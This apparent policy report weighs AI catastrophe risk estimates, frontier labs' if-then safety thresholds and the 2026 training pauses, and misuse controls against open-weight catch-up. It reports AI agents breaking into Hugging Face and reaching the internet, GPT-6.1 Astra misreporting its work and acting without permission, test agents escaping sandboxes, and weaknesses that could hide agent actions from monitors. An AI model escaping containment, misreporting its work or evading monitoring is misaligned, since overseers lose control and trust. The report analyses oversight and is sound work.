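Small gains multiply when a project has many steps. In a trial with novices, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a weapon took five such steps and AI had the same effect on each, AI would multiply the chance of completing all five by 1.4⁵, or about 5. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be about 0.2 or 120. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making an attack anywhere from much less likely to vastly more likely to succeed.

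That range is too wide to be useful, and several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. It uses the same end of the interval for every step, which assumes that the error is the same in each. If the errors were independent, the range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 22. A real project might also have more or fewer than five steps, and AI may not help with some of them.

Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a multiplier as large as 120 is possible only for someone whose initial chance is very small. A novice with a 50% chance at each of five steps has a 3% chance of completing them all, and even perfect help could multiply that by only 32. If the chance at each step were 10%, a factor of 120 would raise the chance of finishing from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 800.

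The trial also partly tests whether the gains at each step can be multiplied. If AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete each of the three core tasks, it should have made them about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, and the upper end of the interval for that comparison was 2.62. Too few people finished for this to be conclusive, but it suggests that multiplying the steps overstates how much mid-2025 models helped novices.

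### Published estimates and how people made them

No one has used evaluation results to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. The published figures are judgements, and most concern longer periods and systems more capable than today's.

For biology, the most relevant estimate comes from a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3% as things stood and 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute reported that OpenAI's o3 already seemed to perform at that level. But the experts were guessing how far test scores would translate into attacks, and the more recent novice trial suggests that they translate poorly.

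In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The final median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among skilled forecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a disaster caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070 also rests on his own judgement of each premise.

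Anthropic's verbal ratings are based on far more information about actual models than any of the forecasts are, but Anthropic has the most to lose from a higher rating.

### The range that the evidence allows

For the models of December 2026, a range for the next twelve months is more useful than a single figure.

AI adds perhaps 0.1 to 3 percentage points to the risk of a biological attack that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' two figures imply an increase of about 1.2 points. The true increase could be far smaller if the need for hands-on skill and a shortage of motivated attackers still prevent nearly all attacks. It could be larger because models have improved since the study and seem to help trained groups more than novices.

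A probability of 5% to 30% seems reasonable for a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage with substantial help from a model. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, and one attack of that size in roughly ten years suggests a yearly rate near 10% before models could help much. Attackers now have better tools, but so do defenders, and the strongest models have safeguards. An attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is much less likely, probably no more than 2% or 3%, because nothing on that scale has happened.

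The estimate for catastrophic harm from a model's own actions is the least well supported. If the chance of serious misalignment is between 7% and 14%, as in the example above, and a seriously misaligned model has between a 1% and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, the annual risk is between 0.07% and about 3%. Both input ranges are assumptions. The lower end of the result fits the absence of any disaster so far and the good results from action monitoring. The upper end fits the break-ins of 2026, the growth in hacking ability and the doubts about whether recent tests measured real behaviour. An agent that overreaches could do serious damage without being deeply misaligned, which is another reason not to dismiss the upper end.

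The chance that these particular models end human control is much smaller. If Carlsmith's 10% were spread evenly from 2022 to 2070, it would come to about 0.2% a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from later, more capable models that developers have not yet trained, and tests of Astra or Mythos 5.2 cannot examine those. An estimate below 0.1% for the coming year therefore seems right, though no evaluation measures this probability, and someone who starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's view of future systems could reasonably go higher.

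## Thresholds meant to trigger a pause, and what triggered the pauses of 2026

AI companies have no reliable estimate of how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but they still have to decide when to stop work on it. Their usual method is the if-then commitment. A company names a dangerous capability, names the safeguards it would then need, and promises to stop if a model reaches the capability before the safeguards are ready. It makes the promise before it has a finished model that would be expensive to hold back.

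### If-then commitments as first drafts

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) defended these commitments while admitting that they were often vague and poorly justified. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. AI companies face a much wider and less well understood set of dangers, and Karnofsky thought that equally mature methods could take decades to develop. He found it unrealistic to delay AI until then, as some people wanted, or to delay regulation until then, as others did.

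He proposed that companies write their safety rules the way they build products, releasing a rough version early and improving it as problems appear. Critics could then judge a company by how often it revises its rules and whether it lists open questions and eventually answers them. OpenAI's rules faced that test in August 2026, when one of its models approached the highest level in those rules for the first time.

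### What the highest thresholds require

When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies some time ago, all three set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ much more.

OpenAI has the most explicit stopping rule. The latest public version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

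OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability in self-improvement is met if a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for faster research is a doubling of speed. If AI tripled a company's research speed, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's second test, so two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions about whether to act.

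Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has since reached at least version 3.3. Thresholds still determine which safeguards Anthropic plans and what it must assess in its risk reports. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. That promise depends on the company's overall judgment, and no particular test result would trigger it.

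Google's Frontier Safety Framework relies on Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a relevant level, the framework calls for a review of the safety case before an external launch, according to a quotation on Winsome Marketing's blog. In September 2025 Google said it would extend these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A review before launch or internal use can keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it comes after much of the training.

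| Framework | At the highest thresholds | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (3.0, February 2026, and later) | Stronger safeguards and a published risk report, with no general pledge to pause | Anthropic need not pause unless it has a significant lead |
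| Google's Frontier Safety Framework (3.1, April 2026) | Review of a safety case before launch | In the February 2025 version, Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar rules |

### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's exception applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It may then reduce its own requirements if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

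This reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If attackers can already use a rival's model that lacks safeguards, OpenAI prevents less harm by putting safeguards on an equally capable one. The reasoning is much weaker for harm that a model causes without human direction. A rival's badly contained agents don't make OpenAI's agents any safer, and a second swarm of agents adds to the danger. OpenAI's clause applies to whole areas of capability, such as cybersecurity, and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

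These exceptions also give every company a reason to continue in a close race if each will stop only when it has a lead or when others are equally careful. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its 30 November proposal for limits on superintelligence. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wrote that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and argued that shared standards would remove the penalty for being careful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses did not bind other companies, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, when Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model.

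### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, taking into account the safeguards, the number of users and everything else that affects the outcome.

For example, a regulator could require that a model raise the yearly chance of an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by no more than 0.01 percentage points. If the model would raise it by 2 points without safeguards, its safeguards would have to remove 99.5% of the added risk. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its refusals. If refusals reduced the risk in the same proportion, the model would still add 0.17 points, or 17 times the limit, and classifiers, monitoring and restricted access would have to reduce that to 0.01.

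Risk thresholds are closer to what the public cares about. A model capable of great harm may be safe enough in a well-guarded laboratory, and a weaker one may be too dangerous if thousands of copies run unsupervised. But applying a risk threshold requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and plausible estimates for catastrophe caused by a model's own actions in the coming year range from 0.07% to about 3%. If the limit were 1%, that evidence would not show whether a model was well below it or well above it.

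OpenAI combines the two ideas. A capability result triggers a review, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. The framework doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little. This is the framework's most important weakness, because a company that wants to continue can meet an undefined standard more easily than a numerical limit.

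The framework also has no threshold for how often a model misbehaves. It lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies and takes into account when it designs safeguards. Neither triggers a halt by itself, and the ability to self-replicate doesn't either.

### Safety cases for training

In September OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule for training, based on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

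The change from capability thresholds to safety cases means that training stops unless the company can argue convincingly that the model is safe, rather than continuing unless a test shows that the model is dangerous. The absence of bad results is therefore not enough to justify further training.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case has to address how training could teach the model bad behaviour, including through flawed tasks that reward cheating; whether the sandbox and the systems around it can contain the model; and whether monitors would notice known kinds of misbehaviour.

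Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

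This procedure would make it harder for one enthusiastic team to carry on regardless. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and would lose something by using it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. By 18 November it had introduced a safety-case process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

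### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced or later disclosed at least nine stops and holds in 2026. They ranged from holding back a finished product to stopping nearly all work with a company's strongest models, and some overlapped.

| Began | What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Evaluation result: hacking ability | About four months | Release of the next version in June |
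| July | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident: the attack on Hugging Face | Varied | New isolation, one workload at a time |
| July or August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Incident: the same attack | Two weeks | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell below new security standards | Evaluation result: possible Critical rating | Varied | Moving each workload to a more secure environment |
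| By 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both the attack and the Astra result | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Apparently an incident: break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Incident: an agent reached the internet | 11 days | Attacks by its own test agents, then repairs |
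| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluation result: deception and exceeding its authority | Still in force on 18 November | Not ended |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

The July and August steps at OpenAI are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and the preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the attack to harden its training systems, so the attack seems to have been the main cause of that pause.

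On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra but still held back some smaller experimental runs. The September stop came just over three weeks later, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and was broader than the August pauses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

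Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, and said they had not found an easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. The exercise is a good argument for a pause, because in 11 days OpenAI found serious holes that it had missed during the August work.

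In a separate case, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and notes that Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI kept the pre-trained base, from which it hoped to train later models.

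Anthropic held back Mythos longer than any other model. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, according to the software blog techtrenches.dev. The blog also reports that Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until the classifiers that block misuse improve.

Unlike the other stops in the table, the delay to Anthropic's next model was not prompted by an incident or test result, according to the company. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, mainly to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment. Amodei has said the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

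### How many pauses came from evaluations

Evaluation results alone triggered three of the nine stops and holds, or one third. Incidents triggered four, counting Anthropic's August halts, and precaution triggered one. Both an incident and an evaluation triggered the remaining one, which affected OpenAI's largest training run. The share is the same if OpenAI's four steps in July and August count as one pause with two causes, since evaluations alone then account for two of six pauses.

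The thresholds look less influential when pauses in development are counted separately from delayed releases. Two of the three evaluation results only delayed a release. One of those releases was GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed tests of how it tends to behave, something the frameworks' capability thresholds don't cover. Seven stops affected training, testing or internal work. A dangerous-capability result was the sole cause of one and contributed to another.

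To apply an if-then commitment, a company must know whether its model has the dangerous ability and whether its safeguards are good enough. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for the ability, but in 2026 companies learned about their safeguards mostly when those safeguards failed. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity before the attack on Hugging Face, so it knew that its models could hack, but it had overestimated how well it could contain them.

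An incident is a worse trigger than an evaluation because by then something has already gone wrong. OpenAI slowed work on Astra before Astra had done any known harm outside the company, but it cut off its agents' internet access only after they had broken into Hugging Face. Nine cases at two companies are too few for the exact shares to mean much, but a plan that relied on capability thresholds alone would have missed most of the occasions when these companies decided they needed to stop.

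OpenAI has tried to make incidents trigger a stop sooner. Under its August rules, monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The goal is to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

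This is still an if-then commitment, but the condition is something a model does. It depends on monitors noticing that behavior, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its goals (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November suggests requiring developers to show they can still monitor a model before they let it cross the first limit on capabilities.

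### What "Critical" required of OpenAI, and what OpenAI did

The Astra episode is the only time a company has publicly said that its model had reached a threshold that calls for halting development. When OpenAI announced the possible rating on 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

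The framework uses the word "halt", which is stronger than "slow", and OpenAI didn't halt all work on Astra. On 18 August, some training and evaluation was continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on whether it had "specified" a Critical standard when it listed its controls on 7 August. If it had, it met the condition for ending the halt on the day it announced the problem, and only had to make sure that each activity complied. If it hadn't, it should have stopped everything. The framework doesn't settle the question because it never says what a Critical standard contains. On a strict reading, the halt ends when OpenAI writes a standard, and a separate clause requires the safeguards to work.

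OpenAI had also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the document, most of which, according to Axios, dated from 2023. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, judged the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, and began releasing the model two days later. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. By Karnofsky's test this is a poor result, because OpenAI had itself identified the missing Critical standard as an open question and had nearly sixteen months to answer it.

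OpenAI's actions were better than its paperwork. The threshold led to delays, heavier monitoring and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it may have recognised some of the tests, and AISI later found that Astra sometimes attacked outside systems in other simulations.

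The judgement that safeguards were sufficient also had to cover the research environment, where later models were still in training. In August OpenAI wrote that its new network controls were designed so that one compromised workload or service could not, by itself, give a model unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September a configuration error let a research model reach the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, and the access was limited. But the company had relied on those controls when it restarted its largest training run, and it had to stop again within weeks.

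The release began 27 days after the first warning. The rule helped by making OpenAI more careful during those weeks, but the company decided what the rule meant, whether it had complied and when it could continue. A threshold that allows this much discretion is effective only if the people applying it want it to be.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

The main complaint about the delay on techtrenches.dev is that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original plan to start pre-training in November or will see the run begin. The company is the only source for both dates, and it also decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) raised a similar doubt, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and be using the time for their later training, which would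 make the "pause" part of its normal cycle.

The timing adds to the suspicion, because Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares. The share price rose 15.9% that day. But techtrenches.dev acknowledges that funds tracking a stock index had to buy the shares the same day, so the rise doesn't show whether investors expected the delay to hurt the company.

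There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, and even techtrenches.dev concludes that Anthropic probably did move something. An employee who knew that the delay was a sham could also tell a regulator or a journalist. These safeguards make an outright lie risky, but they don't show whether the six-week delay disadvantaged Anthropic or whether the company used the time well.

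Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with "employee-like access" and can assess its safety practices for themselves. He committed Anthropic in September to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November Amodei called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and testing, and create a power to block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

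An embedded evaluator could probably verify a training pause quite well. Pre-training a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for a long time, so records of computing use should show whether a run has begun. Anthropic gave METR figures on its training compute during METR's stay this autumn. The evaluator could also check whether the company had met the requirements for restarting.

Anthropic's new waiting period would be harder to check. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. A tool that lets researchers run experiments faster could serve either kind of research, so an evaluator would need to know what people used the model for as well as when they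 used it. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but techtrenches.dev objects that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

Outside evaluators need more than access to check a company's claims. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review at OpenAI had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish only part of it. Although evaluators can support an honest company's account under these conditions, they would struggle to expose a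 dishonest company if they needed its permission to get access, investigate and publish.

Evaluators also have to arrive early. In December, an evaluator at Anthropic could confirm that pre-training had not begun, but would need documents from before the decision to pause to confirm that the company had planned to start it in November. A pause like OpenAI's in September, which interrupted work under way, would be easier to verify because the computing records should show the jobs stopping and restarting.

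## Whether misuse risk is a reason to halt, and what to halt

People who want to misuse a model need access to it, and a company can restrict access without stopping training. It can withhold the model, filter what users ask, check who users are and protect the weights from theft. Anyone who wants to halt development because of misuse therefore has to show that these less drastic measures fail or stop working too soon.

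### Restricting access

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. In April it gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic still gives Mythos only to organisations that apply, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

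Alarm about Mythos also led the White House to create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

Filters seem to stop casual attackers. Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways around the safeguards on Claude models, and none worked. The same techniques succeeded 64% to 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In this study Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and results from simple techniques are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

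OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its refusals. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance that at least one would work. Real attempts are not independent, but it would still be unwise to rely on refusals alone. Classifiers may block a request that the model accepts, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying.

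Vetting works best for a short list of known organisations and is much harder with millions of ordinary accounts, partly because customers can hide behind resellers. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that sell access to Claude through overseas proxies. None of these controls would work if the model's weights were stolen, and Anthropic thinks a determined state might manage to steal them.

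### How soon an uncontrolled copy arrives

Restricting one company's model is useful only until attackers can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar figure using a combined index of cyber benchmarks.

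The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse and exaggerate the gap. AISI uses its own tests and thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, so its shorter figure is still credible.

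Mythos is the best worked example of the interval.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic finds that Mythos is unusually good at hacking and holds back its general release |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders |
| June | Anthropic releases the next version |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays publishing the weights by two weeks |
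| About 28 August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |

On this timeline, an uncontrolled copy appeared between six and seven months after the first dangerous result. Most defenders outside Anthropic had less than five months' warning, because they learned of the danger only in April.

Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. But on Barry's index, GLM-5.3 is where closed models stood six to seven months earlier, around January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers therefore got a model that matched Mythos Preview at one important skill but probably not at everything.

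GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough. Anthropic gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Nobody can now restore those refusals in the altered model by updating the original.

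Z.ai did take some care by giving selected security partners access during the two-week delay, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this restriction was temporary, unlike those that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most cyber-capable models.

Astra came out on 3 September. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027. If Epoch AI's figure for the cyber gap understates it by half, that model will appear in autumn 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made this spring, so even the later date is uncertain.

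### What defenders can do in the meantime

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that keeping a fixed level of ability out of everyone's hands forever is hopeless, because the cost of reproducing that level falls quickly after the first model reaches it. Governments would have to watch more and more people using cheaper and cheaper computers. She supports delaying the spread for a limited time, which is more realistic.

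For cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Mozilla's experience shows how much a defender can do with early access to such models. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to better models and to its own better methods for directing them, so an organisation without Mozilla's engineers should expect smaller gains.

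A security fix protects users only once they install it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it turned eight of them into working exploits by itself. It did the same with eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. By October, attackers could do some of this with a downloaded model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

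Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes within the buffer. If a software company needs two months to find and fix a flaw and a hospital needs six more to install the update, a seven-month buffer leaves the hospital exposed for a month. Installing the update a month sooner would help the hospital as much as slowing down AI by a month.

Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples. Most of these measures take years, which is a problem if the buffer lasts months.

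Toner also proposes starting the buffer earlier by predicting dangerous abilities. Disclosure is an even easier way to start it earlier. Anthropic knew about Mythos in February, so telling defenders then, even without giving them the model, could have given them up to two more months to prepare.

### Whether stopping training would lengthen the interval

Stopping training cannot withdraw a model that already exists. Z.ai's weights are public, and Chinese developers can keep learning from the American models already on sale. A halt could affect only abilities no model has yet, and its effect depends on how much trailing developers rely on leading ones.

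ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. The calculation starts with a finding by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese companies. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

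ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Drafting includes buying training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, picking up research ideas and stealing secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting is worth more than IFP's 6.5 months.

These figures are rough. IFP had little direct evidence about distillation and relied partly on published experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk would also add two months to the American lead because American companies wait longer to release their best models, but its headline figure doesn't seem to include those months. Some of the benefit of following may already be disappearing. Anthropic claims that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a customer can still see the steps a model takes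 while writing code, and those steps are useful for training a model to hack.

The table compares four policies for a future ability that American developers would otherwise reach in six months. It assumes that Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind with help from American models and 13 months behind without it, and that they publish their model weights immediately.

| Policy | American model has the ability | Open-weight model has it | Time when only the American developer and its chosen defenders have it |
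|---|---|---|---|
| Normal release | Month 6 | Month 12.5 | 6.5 months |
| Release only to vetted defenders | Month 6 | Month 12.5 to 19 | 6.5 to 13 months |
| American developers stop training for a year | Month 18 | Month 12.5 to 19 | One month at most, perhaps none |
| All developers stop training for a year | Month 18 | Month 24.5 | 6.5 months |

An American halt might delay the uncontrolled copy by several months, but it would use up most or all of the time when defenders have the better model. A restricted release could cause the same delay without shortening that head start. If everyone halted, the danger would arrive a year later and the defenders' head start would stay the same.

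The year-long stop in the table is harsher than the options ChinaTalk examined. It concluded that limits on computing power or on the use of AI for research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects that longer delays before release would preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

The Mythos case suggests that 13 months is too optimistic an estimate for a hold by a single company. Anthropic withheld Mythos, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched an early version of it on ExploitBench within seven months of the first warning. During that time, Z.ai could have learned from other American models, including GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks. A hold would slow followers more if all the leading companies observed it.

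Chinese policy could matter as much as American policy, because a Chinese model can be controlled until its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed publication by two weeks. If Beijing required developers to wait six months before publishing models with strong hacking ability, the delay would be about as long as the time ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers gain by following American ones. *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether China's leaders will license such models, lock them down or let developers publish them, a question that is still open.

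### Resilience instead of a halt

People can accept that misuse is a real danger and still oppose a halt, on the grounds that controls on the technology are expensive and become less effective over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* compares these controls with nuclear nonproliferation, which has needed an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nonproliferation worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, whereas a downloaded model requires no such material.

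The comparison is weaker for training than for use. Frontier training still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Toner thinks export controls on these could limit how many developers reach the frontier. But chip controls cannot keep an old ability scarce. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's computer matched frontier performance within a year.

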